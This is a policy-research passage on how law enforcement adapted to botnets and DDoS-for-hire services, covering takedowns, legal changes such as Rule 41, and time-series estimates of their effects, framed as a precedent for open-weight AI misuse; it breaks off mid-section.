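# How well police and courts adapted to earlier digital tools, and what that predicts for open-weight AI

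## What it means for police and courts to adapt, and how to measure it

General-purpose digital tools, such as encrypted messaging, anonymising browsers, cryptocurrency and image-generating software, are programs and network services that have many lawful uses but also make several kinds of crime easier. Since the early 2000s, offenders have used these tools, or built criminal services out of them, to run botnets (networks of infected computers under an offender's remote control), hold companies' data for ransom, sell drugs on hidden websites, hide their conversations from the police, and make deepfakes (synthetic images, videos or voice recordings that convincingly depict real people). Police forces, courts and legislatures responded to each of these, often late and with mixed results. Their record is the nearest thing to a precedent for the misuse of open-weight AI models, which are models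 whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter them without the developer's involvement.

In these cases, a useful tool spreads in months, while the legal powers and police skills needed to deal with its misuse take years to arrive. For example, anyone could install an anonymising browser in a few minutes, but until late 2016 a US judge could, with few exceptions, authorise searches only of devices in the judge's own district, which was little help when nobody knew where a device was. *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Wilde and Landi, 2024) describes a 2015 case in which the FBI seized a server in North Carolina that hosted child abuse material, ran the site for two weeks, and planted software on the devices of more than 1,300 visitors to identify them. Some defendants successfully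 contested the charges because the warrant was valid only in the district where a judge had issued it. Under the rule as revised in late 2016, investigators can use a single warrant for any number of devices if technical means conceal their location, or if the victims live in five or more districts. Britain and France also widened police hacking powers in 2016.

A police force can be very active and still have adapted badly, because adaptation also includes the rules of evidence, the reach of a warrant, and whether a conviction survives a challenge.

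### The means available

Arrest removes an offender from the trade, but only if investigators know who the offender is and the country where the offender lives will cooperate. Wilde and Landi report delays of months or years under legal assistance treaties, with no guarantee of extradition. When arrest isn't possible, prosecutors can still name the suspect publicly. In an indictment unsealed in May 2024, for example, US prosecutors accused Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, of leading the ransomware group LockBit, according to Security Magazine. Governments can also impose sanctions that forbid people and firms under their jurisdiction to deal with the suspect, so a victim who then pays that person a ransom risks breaking the law.

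In a takedown, police seize or disable the servers, domains or accounts that a criminal service depends on. They usually need a court order and the help of a hosting firm or domain registrar. Some operations also remove malicious software from victims' computers, often without the victims' knowledge. Investigators can also trace the proceeds, now mostly in cryptocurrency, and seize them at an exchange or in a wallet whose keys they have obtained.

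Police can also infiltrate a service, or run it themselves. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Dutch police secretly monitored the darknet market Hansa while many customers moved there from AlphaBay, a rival that the authorities had just closed, and notes that the tactic raises questions of entrapment. Warnings are milder and much cheaper. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) has aimed them at customers of booters, sites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Many of these customers wrongly believe that buying an attack is legal, so the NCA set up fake booters that showed a legal warning to anyone who registered, and bought search advertisements with the same message.

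Legislatures can place duties on companies, such as an obligation to report incidents, check customers or remove material. Companies sometimes act without any law. The hacking forum HackForums closed its booter section in October 2016, and Collier, Thomas and colleagues report in *Booting the Booters* that the immediate cause was a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. New criminal offences tend to come last, and prosecutors can often manage without them. British courts, for example, convicted booter operators under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

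Each of these means needs a point of control, which is a server, company, payment route, person or legal duty through which the authorities can limit misuse. Points of control become less effective as the authorities use them. Vu and colleagues found that 88% of the 49 booter domains the FBI seized in December 2022 had registrars in the United States, within easy reach of an American court. Of the 13 more it seized the following May, 69% did. The numbers are small, but the drop is consistent with operators having learned to avoid American registrars.

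### Displacement, rebound and response lags

Displacement is the movement of offenders or customers to another service, method or place after police act. It can be mistaken for success. Collier and colleagues think that after police action in December 2018 some booters switched to an attack method that the researchers' sensors did not record, so part of the fall in their main dataset may reflect a change of technique. Displacement across borders is even harder to detect in national crime figures. Since the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, ransomware groups have tended to avoid prominent Western targets. Two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think-tank, told The Economist that one consequence was more attacks on poorer countries with weaker defences.

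Rebound time is how long criminal activity takes to return to its earlier level after police act. It depends heavily on which activity one counts. Of the 48 booters whose domains were seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Attacks took about six weeks to return to their earlier level. Visits to the returning sites settled 80–90% below their predecessors' traffic. Six weeks is the fairest figure because attacks are the closest of the three measures to actual harm.

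Three response lags measure the delay before adaptation begins. Each starts at the first well-documented serious misuse of a tool. One ends at the first major police action, another at the first law written for the problem, and the third at the first measured reduction in harm.

The choice of starting date can make the same police response look quick or negligent. Suppose a firm releases voice-cloning software in January 2020. In March 2021 a local newspaper reports a fraud that may have involved it. In September 2022 a court judgment describes in detail how a gang used a cloned voice to steal a company's payroll, and in June 2024 police break up the largest such gang. The police lag is 53 months if counted from the release, 39 from the newspaper story and 21 from the judgment.

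Measuring the lag from documented misuse leaves out the months when there was nothing to police and avoids relying on rumours that nobody can check. But misuse becomes well documented only after somebody investigates it, so a force that was slow to notice gets a later starting date and looks faster than it was. The end date can also mislead. A long wait for a new law means little if an old one already covered the conduct, and the lag to a measured reduction can't be calculated if nobody took measurements.

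### Estimating an effect

A takedown affects a whole market at once, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. They usually use an interrupted time series instead, projecting the trend from before the takedown forward and comparing the projection with what happened.

Suppose attacks rise by 20 a week, from 1,000 in week 1 to 1,180 in week 10, and police then seize the largest sites at the end of week 10.

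| Week | Projected attacks | Observed attacks | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| 12 | 1,220 | 900 | 320 |
| 13 | 1,240 | 1,040 | 200 |
| 14 | 1,260 | 1,180 | 80 |
| 15 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 0 |

The shortfalls add up to 1,000 attacks prevented. Comparing each week with week 10 instead of with the trend would give only 800. Attacks return to their earlier level in week 14, so the rebound time is four weeks, although they are still 80 below the trend that week.

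Suppose weeks 11 and 12 fall over Christmas, when attacks drop by 200 a week every year. The projection then has to come down by 400, and the police can take credit for preventing 600 attacks instead of 1,000.

Real studies do the same thing with a regression. Collier and colleagues used one suited to counts that scatter widely, called a negative binomial regression. In outline:

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend × week + seasonal terms + effect × D

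Here D is 1 in the weeks when the police action is assumed to have an effect and 0 in all others. Because the model uses logarithms, an effect of *b* multiplies the expected number of attacks by *e*^*b*. For the FBI's operation of December 2018, which seized 15 booter domains, the estimate of *b* was −0.393. Since *e*^−0.393 is about 0.675, attacks were about a third below the level expected from the trend and the season. The effect lasted an estimated ten weeks.

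The method works only if the earlier trend would have continued, the action took effect quickly, and nothing else important happened at the same moment. The last condition is hard to meet when police act just before Christmas, because attacks often dip around then anyway. Police tend to choose that time because they expect more gaming and more attacks over the holidays. Vu and colleagues checked Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, and found a statistically significant fall in two of their four datasets. They therefore treat the drop after the December 2022 seizures as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

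In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same December 2018 operation using traffic records from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They found only a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues note that this reduction was smaller than the one they found, and suggest that Kopp's team modelled too few months to account for seasonal changes. That is plausible, but the two teams also measured different traffic, which could also explain the difference.

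The researchers in the booter studies chose the start and length of each effect partly by looking at the time series of attacks, a weakness that more data would not fix. Collier and colleagues marked the periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions and then found that these periods matched known police actions. Any period chosen this way will show a drop. The match with police actions is good evidence that something happened, but the exact number of weeks is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

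### What counts as success

Even a perfect estimate of how many attacks an operation prevented would not show whether it was worth doing. Wilde and Landi found no standard way to measure that, and list several candidates, including hours of lost work, money lost and victims spared. Officials often judge an operation against their own expectations. European participants in the 2021 takedown of Emotet, a large botnet, expected it to return within months. It took almost a year, and they told Wilde and Landi that they "considered that success."

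Police operations can be worthwhile even if they don't end a crime for good. If police take an attack service offline for a year, nobody can use it for attacks in that year. Similarly, no one concludes from the occasional bank robbery that laws against theft are useless. But operations also have drawbacks that assessments of their results seldom include. Police who seize a server may lose a source of intelligence, and criminals who learn how investigators found them may hide better next time.

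In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, a report from RUSI and the research organisation Virtual Routes, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues offer a more orderly way to judge an operation. They grade it on four dimensions: severity (how hard it hit), scope (how much of the criminal business it reached), longevity and reversibility (how long the damage lasted and how easily offenders could undo it), and signalling value (what message it sent to offenders, victims and other governments). The report uses these dimensions to assess operations against Emotet and three ransomware groups, REvil, Hive and LockBit. One of its aims is to stop governments from mistaking publicity for impact.

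The framework also separates effects on a single group (the actor level) from effects on the whole criminal trade (the ecosystem level). This is probably its most useful feature, because an intervention can succeed at one level and fail at the other. The booter seizures of December 2022 did well at the actor level, since 23 of the 48 services never returned. At the ecosystem level, attacks were back within about six weeks, perhaps because new sites had taken the customers. Signalling is a separate effect that attack counts don't capture. In the small number of relevant HackForums posts that Vu and colleagues read, the belief that booters were legal, or that police ignored them, was much rarer than five years before.

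### Limits of the data

Most cybercrime is never reported to the police. The FBI's annual figure for losses, $12.5 billion in 2023, is based on complaints from victims, so it can rise because crime rose or because more people complained. A well-publicised police operation may encourage reporting, making crime appear to grow just after police have reduced it.

Researchers fill the gap partly with data that criminals publish about themselves. About three-quarters of booters advertise with a running total of attacks on their websites. Collier and colleagues checked these totals for fakery and found a few crude cases, including a counter that started at 150,000 and another that they excluded because round thousands appeared too often. The totals from the ten busiest sites passed statistical tests that simple made-up numbers would probably fail. Ransomware groups post victims' names and data on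 leak pages, which Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues used to assess five types of police intervention. But a group has little reason to list a victim who paid promptly, so listings could fall because there were fewer attacks or because more victims paid promptly.

Security companies hold some of the best records, but they have a commercial motive that could bias their counts because they sell protection against the threat they are counting. The same concern applies to cryptocurrency-tracing firms that estimate ransom payments. Company data can also be incomplete. NETSCOUT, which supplied Vu and colleagues with 32.9 million attack records, receives alerts only from customers who agree to share them, and only for attacks of medium severity or above. It may miss a typical booter attack, which lasts five to ten minutes.

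Different sources can give very different counts of attacks. Before the December 2022 seizures, one network of honeypots (decoy machines that attackers mistake for exploitable servers) recorded about 45,000 attacks a week, another recorded about 80,000, and the booters' own counters added up to about 55 million. Any estimate of the true number is therefore almost worthless. After the seizures, the first network's count fell to about 25,000, the second's to about 40,000 and the booters' total to about 45 million. When such different measures all drop in the same weeks, the fall is probably real, though its size remains uncertain.

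No dataset can show what would have happened without the police action, but occasionally another country can serve as a rough comparison. The NCA showed its search advertisements only in Britain, from late December 2017 to June 2018, and Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets kept rising. This is better evidence than a projected trend because booter users in the two countries share a language and many online communities, so attacks on both would normally be expected to grow together. Few police operations allow such a comparison. When police dismantle a ransomware group, potential victims in every country benefit at the same time, so researchers have to use the group's past activity to estimate the attacks it would otherwise have carried out.

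## Botnets: seizing servers, suing operators and cleaning infected computers

Police have been dealing with botnets for more than twenty years. Most owners of the infected computers don't know anything is wrong. The operator uses the computers, or rents them out, for spam, bank fraud, flooding attacks and delivering ransomware. What police can seize depends on how the operator sends commands, and operators have redesigned their command systems several times to make seizure harder.

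### How operators control a botnet

In the simplest design, the malware (malicious software) on each infected computer regularly contacts a central server for instructions. Some very large botnets still work this way. In June 2026 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) announced action against one with at least 17 million infected devices, controlled through 200 servers, all in the Netherlands. Seizing the servers stops the commands but leaves the malware in place. An operator who can put a new server where the malware will look for it regains control of the botnet.

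Some malware therefore contains a domain generation algorithm, a formula that uses the date to produce a new list of domain names. The operator has to register only one name on the day's list, but the authorities have to work out the formula and block every name in advance. At 1,000 names a day, they have to block 30,000 a month, often by working with registries in several countries.

A peer-to-peer botnet can run without a central server. Each infected computer keeps a list of others and passes commands to them. Well-made malware also checks each command for the operator's digital signature, so police can't broadcast their own order to shut down. But police can add their own machines to the network and fill the infected computers' lists with those machines' addresses, until the infected computers communicate only with the police. This is a form of sinkholing, which means diverting infected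 computers' traffic to servers the operator doesn't control.

On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike did this to Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet active since 2003. Authorities in four countries seized related domains, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, which mentions no arrests. At its peak, the botnet gave its operator access to as many as a million computers, according to Europol, cited in The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* puts the number at the time of the operation at just over 15,000. If the two counts are at all comparable, Sality had lost nearly all its computers before the operation, presumably because owners replaced them.

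### Early prosecutions and Microsoft's lawsuits

Jeanson Ancheta, a Californian, was one of the first Americans charged with running botnets for profit. The FBI arrested him in November 2005. He had sold access to infected computers to people who wanted to send spam or flood websites with traffic, and in 2006 a judge sentenced him to nearly five years in prison. Existing computer-crime law was enough to convict him, but it was much less useful against operators in Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens.

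In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a botnet that sent spam, as "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia. It based its claims on computer-crime and anti-spam statutes, trademark law and trespass. It asked the judge to act before the operators heard of the case, so that they wouldn't have time to move their operation. The judge ordered the company that runs the .com registry to disable 277 domains. A company can bring such a case without knowing who the defendants are, and it usually wins by default because they don't appear in court.

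Microsoft's next target, in March 2011, was Rustock, then one of the largest sources of spam in the world. US marshals accompanied Microsoft staff to hosting companies in several cities to seize its servers. Spam fell sharply and Rustock didn't come back, although police arrested nobody.

These suits let a private company run an operation that can harm bystanders, and a judge who hears only one side may not notice the danger. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained control of nearly two dozen domains belonging to No-IP, whose service had many ordinary customers as well as criminal users. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious traffic, but its filter couldn't handle the load, and according to No-IP millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. Microsoft returned the domains within days.

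### GameOver Zeus and the change to Rule 41

US prosecutors borrowed the civil method in April 2011 against Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking details. A court let them replace its servers with their own and send infected computers in the United States a command to stop the malware. The malware restarted whenever a computer rebooted, so the replacement servers had to keep sending the command. The number of American computers contacting the servers each day fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000 in less than two weeks.

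GameOver Zeus was harder to take down because it was a peer-to-peer botnet with a domain generation algorithm as a backup. It had infected between 500,000 and a million computers, and its operators had used it to steal more than $100 million and to spread the ransomware CryptoLocker. In June 2014 the FBI and police in about ten other countries seized servers, blocked the backup domains and corrupted the lists that the infected computers kept of each other. Prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, who is still at large. Within six weeks a new version without the peer-to-peer system was circulating, but the original network never recovered. This was one of the most successful takedowns without an arrest, and it took unusual technical effort.

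A revision to the American warrant rule, Rule 41, gave investigators a more direct power from December 2016 by letting a single warrant cover infected computers across the country. Before that, prosecutors had to rely on civil injunctions or, in principle, apply separately in every district with an infected machine. The FBI first used the new power in April 2017 against Kelihos, another spam botnet. Spanish police arrested its Russian operator, Pyotr Levashov, while he was on holiday in Barcelona, and he later pleaded guilty in the United States. Kelihos did not return, and Levashov's trip to Spain probably contributed as much to the operation's success as the new rule did.

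### Emotet, Qakbot and Operation Endgame

In January 2021 police from eight countries took control of several hundred servers used by Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. Ukrainian police reportedly arrested two suspected members of the group. In April a file that German police had sent through the captured servers removed the malware from victims' computers. Emotet was active again in mid-November.

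Its operators rebuilt it by sending the malware to computers already infected with TrickBot, a separate botnet. Microsoft had obtained a court order against TrickBot's servers in October 2020, but TrickBot had recovered within weeks. So the thorough takedown failed partly because the earlier, less thorough one had not shut TrickBot down permanently.

Qakbot's operators sold the same kind of access. In August 2023 the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, sent an uninstaller to about 700,000 infected computers, and took $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The FBI announced no arrests. By December a small campaign was spreading a new version of Qakbot. In May 2025 US prosecutors charged a Russian with leading the group and alleged that he had found other ways into companies' networks since the takedown.

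Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, is an attempt to deal with this by targeting several services at once and then following up with further action. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes the target as "initial access malware", the programs criminals use to get into a computer before they install ransomware or steal data.

| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests |
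|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee | over 100 | over 2,000 | 4 |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, DanaBot, Bumblebee | about 300 | 650 | warrants for 20 suspects |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | over 1,025 | 20 | 1 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | none in Eurojust's announcement |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 | action against main suspects |

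Bumblebee was back by October 2024, five months after the first round, and police had to target it again the following May. They also acted twice against StealC, which steals passwords. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports that police dismantled 102 of its servers in November, five months after the June seizures. Either the operators had rebuilt or police had missed a large part of the network the first time.

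SocGholish infected computers through fake browser updates on hacked websites. In June 2026, police took down 106 of its servers and cleaned about 15,000 websites (Help Net Security, *Law enforcement hits SocGholish*, 2026). The same round of police action froze €41 million in cryptocurrency (Baba Aissa, *Opération Endgame*, 2026). It's too early to judge how long the disruption will last.

The number of servers seized in a round is a poor guide to its value. In November 2026 police seized 120 CastleRAT servers and 14 Gootloader servers. CastleRAT had been known only since 2025, but Otto cites US government figures linking Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims and losses of about $28.8 million since 2018.

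Pursuing customers may be the more promising change. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in 'Operation Endgame' follow-up sting* describes how police used a database from the operation's first round to find people who had paid for access to infected computers. Customers are often easier to reach than operators, and new ones will be harder to attract once a service has exposed its existing customers.

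### How operators adapted in 2015 and 2016

Few researchers have measured what operators do after a takedown. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations that police had targeted in late 2015. The security company Symantec supplied records from 12 million customers who had agreed to share data about their downloads. The records cover 81.5 million downloads, collected one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016, and show which server each file came from and which program fetched it. The researchers used antivirus labels to identify the three malware families, then tracked each family's servers, domains and files from week to week.

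Police sinkholed Dridex, malware that stole banking details, from 9 October to 8 December 2015, but its network activity kept rising until the end of February 2016. It also used more servers in the United States and Britain, the two countries leading the operation. Ife and colleagues consider whether the operators were retaliating, but also note that police may have sinkholed the servers that controlled the malware and not those that delivered it. The second explanation requires less guesswork about the operators' motives.

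Dorkbot's activity fell sharply after a seizure in December, then continued as before. Its activity had always been erratic, so even the fall may have been chance. Upatre mainly installed Dyre, another banking malware. Upatre downloads fell steeply over the weeks around the arrest of Dyre's operators in Moscow in November 2015. The following April, Upatre's operators largely stopped delivering it through email services and switched to domains probably produced by a domain generation algorithm.

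The study describes these reactions well but can't establish their causes. It has no comparison group, and its data on Dridex start only eight days before the operation. Ife and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Edwards and colleagues, who modelled spam from internet providers and found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks and that the effects of seizures lasted longest. Upatre fits that pattern, but Dorkbot, which also lost servers to a seizure, doesn't.

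### The dispute over removing malware

If police only cut off the operator, the computers stay infected, and the operator or another criminal may take them over. Asking owners to clean their computers works slowly because many never see the message or don't know what to do. Owners also have less reason to act because the harm falls largely on others, such as the next company the botnet attacks. Police who already control a botnet can remove the malware from all its computers in a few days at almost no cost to the owners.

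Such operations have become routine. In September 2024 the FBI sent disabling commands to a botnet that hackers working for the Chinese state had built from home routers and cameras. The botnet had more than 200,000 devices, and the hackers tried and failed to stop the FBI, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. Help Net Security reports that a Vancouver police team disinfected 2,488 computers worldwide during the SocGholish operation. The team included coders as well as investigators, according to the RCMP's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* (2026).

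The main constitutional objection in the United States is that the owners of the infected computers aren't suspected of anything. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically what officers may search or seize, and a warrant for hundreds of thousands of unidentified computers strains that requirement. Owners usually learn of the operation afterwards, if at all, because Rule 41 requires only reasonable efforts to notify them. Senator Ron Wyden, who tried to block the 2016 revision of the rule, also objected that such a large expansion of government hacking had reached Congress as a procedural amendment, which would take effect unless Congress voted to stop it.

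Prosecutors reply that the commands affect only the malware and don't let agents read the owners' files. That is a good answer on privacy if the code works as intended. But an uninstaller sent to 700,000 computers will run on some unusual ones, perhaps in a hospital or a factory, and it isn't obvious who pays if one of them fails.

Cleaning computers in other countries is harder to justify. An American judge's warrant has no force in Brazil, and the consent of a few partner countries doesn't cover computers elsewhere. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 lets investigators reach private data abroad without the other state's permission only if someone with lawful authority over the data consents. Governments have mostly tolerated these clean-ups because they benefit too. They might be less tolerant if China's police began deleting software from computers in Europe.

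Removing malware also doesn't fix the weakness that let it in. An update may fix that weakness on a desktop computer, but cheap cameras and routers often receive no updates, which is partly why Mirai has lasted so long.

### Mirai: a botnet whose code became public

Mirai is the botnet case that most resembles the release of an AI model's weights, because the tool became public and nobody could withdraw it. Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, all Americans aged about twenty, created the botnet in 2016. Their malware searched the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders and tried about sixty factory-set usernames and passwords on them. That September, a Mirai attack took the journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for nearly four days (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018).

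At the end of the month one of Mirai's creators posted its source code on HackForums, probably so that having a copy would no longer be evidence that they wrote it. Three weeks later a Mirai botnet, apparently run by other people, attacked Dyn, a company that directs users to large websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many others unreachable for hours.

The criminal case went well, but by the time it ended, anyone with modest skills could build a new Mirai. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) identified Jha and White as the likely authors in January 2017, and all three men pleaded guilty on 8 December. After they had cooperated extensively with the FBI, a judge sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution, the U.S. Justice Department announced.

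Elliott Peterson, who led the FBI's Mirai investigation, was still pursuing its descendants almost ten years later. Peterson (2026), *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, lists Satori, Masuta and fBot among the variants he had investigated. RapperBot also used Mirai code. According to SecurityWeek, it had between 65,000 and 95,000 devices, and police gained control of it in August 2025 after searching its alleged operator's Oregon home. Researchers had first described it about three years earlier.

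A much larger botnet, Aisuru, had appeared by then. Yoachimik and Pacheco estimated in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* that it had one to four million infected devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that in October 2025 Aisuru's operators used it to start KimWolf, a variant that could reach devices behind a home network's firewall. In January 2026 the security firm Synthient published the weakness that KimWolf exploited. This slowed KimWolf somewhat, but publishing a weakness can also teach rival operators, and other botnets soon copied KimWolf's method.

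Peterson, by now at the Defense Department's investigative service, traced KimWolf by ordinary detective work. An employee of the hosting company Lumen noticed that one of the firm's servers was controlling others in the botnet. Peterson used a search warrant to obtain the server's logs and found internet addresses from which someone had also logged in to two Discord accounts used to discuss the botnet. Other logins to those accounts came from a house in Ottawa.

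On 19 March 2026, American agents seized servers and domains belonging to Aisuru, KimWolf and two rival botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police searched a house in Ottawa the same day but didn't arrest the 23-year-old suspect until 20 May. He has yet to stand trial on the American charge.

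By the time of the arrest, security experts had told Peterson that KimWolf was running again. It now received its commands through Tor, an anonymising network that hides a server's location, so another tip from a hosting company is less likely. The new attacks reached a few terabits per second, compared with about 30 at the botnet's peak. Police had therefore made the botnet much smaller for at least two months, but had also shown its operators where they were vulnerable.

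The effect on attacks in general is harder to see. Cloudflare (2026), which sells protection against them, blocked 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026. It blocked 805 in the second quarter, which began less than two weeks after the seizures. This rise doesn't show that the seizures failed, since Cloudflare doesn't attribute it to these botnets and found a general shift towards attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers.

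Mirai's history suggests that police can still catch people who misuse a public tool, such as an open-weight model, if those people need servers, customers or accounts. Each Mirai botnet needed at least a way to send commands, whereas someone who runs a model on a home computer may not need servers, customers or accounts.

### Dating the three response lags

A reasonable starting point for botnets in general is mid-2004, when Ancheta began the business that a court later described in detail. For Mirai, it is the September 2016 attack on Krebs's website.

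| Lag to | Botnets in general | Mirai and its variants |
|---|---|---|
| First major police action | 17 months (Ancheta's arrest, November 2005) | 15 months (guilty pleas, December 2017) |
| First law written for the problem | 51 months (US statute, September 2008) | 24 months (California, September 2018) |
| First measured reduction in harm | 53 months (McColo, November 2008) | none established |

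The general starting date is debatable. In February 2000 a Canadian teenager used hijacked computers to flood Yahoo, eBay and other sites with traffic, and police arrested him within about two months. Counting from that attack would shorten the police lag and add more than four years to the other two lags.

The 2008 statute made it a felony to damage ten or more computers within a year, however little each owner lost. This suited botnets, which do slight damage to many machines. But if the law that mattered was the revision of Rule 41, which let investigators reach those machines, the lag was 150 months.

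McColo was a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several spam botnets. Its internet providers disconnected it after complaints from journalists and researchers, without police involvement. Ife and colleagues cite a study by Clayton that found a significant fall in spam at a British provider afterwards. The first government operation with a comparable measurement was Coreflood, after 82 months. That measurement was a count of infected computers, which is only a rough guide to harm.

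A California law that took effect in 2020 requires connected devices to have either a unique password or one that the user must set before first use. Britain banned default passwords in 2024. These rules address the weakness that Mirai exploited in 2016, but only in newly sold devices, and KimWolf infected devices in a different way. Mirai's attack on Krebs's website peaked at about 0.6 terabits per second, roughly a fiftieth of KimWolf's record.

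## DDoS-for-hire sites: repeated takedowns and their measured effect

Most people who want to knock someone offline pay a DDoS-for-hire site, or booter, to do it rather than build a botnet. Police have acted against booters repeatedly since 2015, and researchers have measured the results better than they have for almost any other online crime.

### How the trade works

A customer opens an account, chooses a plan and types in the target's internet address. Collier and colleagues put the typical price of a month's attacks at $10 to $20. NightmareStresser, which US authorities seized in September 2026, charged between €25 and €19,999 and had more than 550,000 users, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026). A typical attack is too weak to take down a large website, but it can cut off a household or an unprotected server.

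Many attacks work by reflection. The booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers' much larger replies go to the victim. Some booters instead use botnets or send traffic directly from their own machines.

Most buyers are young people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Some are pupils disrupting online exams, and a few are extortionists. They take few precautions. When Vu and colleagues logged visits to seized booter sites, only about 2% came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through Tor.

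Setting up a booter takes little skill, since ready-made website code is easy to find. Running the attack servers is harder, and it is tedious and risky, so small booters mostly resell the capacity of large ones. Collier, Thomas and colleagues interviewed nine operators for *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021). One bought 70% of their attack capacity from other sites, mostly so they could pose as a customer if the police came. About fifty booters were active at any time, but only the top ten carried out many attacks. One of the largest, vDOS, reportedly earned more than $600,000 in two years. Booters moved from PayPal to cryptocurrency after PayPal began closing their accounts.

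### Why researchers can count the attacks

Booters constantly scan the internet for servers that will reflect their attacks. Researchers' honeypots answer these scans and so get onto the booters' lists. When a booter later tries to use a honeypot, the honeypot records the victim's address without passing on the attack, so researchers don't need victims to report anything.

Collier and colleagues checked their honeypots against a leaked log from Webstresser, a very popular DDoS-for-hire site. The honeypots had recorded about 97% of the site's attacks that used three common reflection methods, but only a third of its probable reflection attacks overall, because they missed most attacks of one frequent type. Honeypot data are therefore a better measure of whether attacks rose or fell than of how many there were.

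The victim's country is a fairly good indicator of the attacker's, because online games tend to match players with others in the same country. This lets researchers test the effect of police action taken in only one country.

### Arrests, sentences and takedowns from 2016 to 2018

Collier and colleagues (2021) counted 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, had no statistically significant effect on attacks. Attacks fell around two of four sentencing events, but longer sentences didn't have larger effects, and the researchers found no discussion of the cases in the booter chat channels they studied. Operators outside Europe and the United States felt fairly safe, and others assumed that anyone in prison had made mistakes they themselves would avoid.

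Closing a shared marketplace had a larger effect. After HackForums shut its booter section in October 2016, attacks fell by about 28% and stayed down for 13 weeks. No later forum took its place, and the trade scattered across small Discord and Telegram channels.

In April 2018 police seized Webstresser's domain and arrested its alleged administrators in four countries. Attacks fell by a quarter, but only for about two weeks. Attacks on Dutch targets rose by 144%, probably in protest at the Dutch police's role.

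The FBI's seizure of 15 domains in December 2018 had a longer effect, lasting about ten weeks. Agents told the researchers that their real targets were the few people who ran the servers. Several quit, leaving resellers who depended on them unable to supply customers. But much of the business went to one large booter the FBI hadn't taken down, which soon accounted for more than 60% of the attacks booters reported.

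The 2021 study reports a 39% fall after this operation. That figure appears to be the earlier model's coefficient of −0.393 read directly as a percentage, but the coefficient converts to a fall of just under a third. If the study's other percentages contain the same error, those falls were also somewhat smaller than reported, though their ranking wouldn't change.

### Britain's search advertisements

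The NCA's search advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, by far the least of any measure in the study. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency showed them to people aged 16 to 24 who searched Google for booters. Psychologists helped design the advertisements, which linked to articles on gaming websites.

The slope of the trend line for attacks on British targets had been 2.9 since July 2016, but was 0.1 during the campaign. Attacks levelled off instead of falling, as one would expect if the advertisements put off newcomers, since existing customers already had a booter and had no reason to search for one.

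The comparison with America, where attacks kept rising, isn't perfect. A British court sentenced a teenager over vDOS a few days before the campaign began, and one of the Webstresser arrests took place in Britain during it. Young people there may have picked up the same warning from the news. But Vu and colleagues report that the effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped, so the advertisements probably caused most of it. Similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

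### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 DDoS-for-hire services, or "booters", about half of those then in operation. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. On 5 May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

Vu and colleagues hosted the warning page shown on the seized domains and logged 20.7 million requests to it. They used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for traffic before the seizures and for traffic to booters that police had left alone. These estimates closely matched their own logs (a correlation of 0.81). Their data on attacks came from two honeypot networks (Hopscotch and AmpPot), NETSCOUT's alerts, and the counters on 207 booters, which they read every Monday for two years. They also collected 1,704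 HackForums posts and 34,438 Telegram messages.

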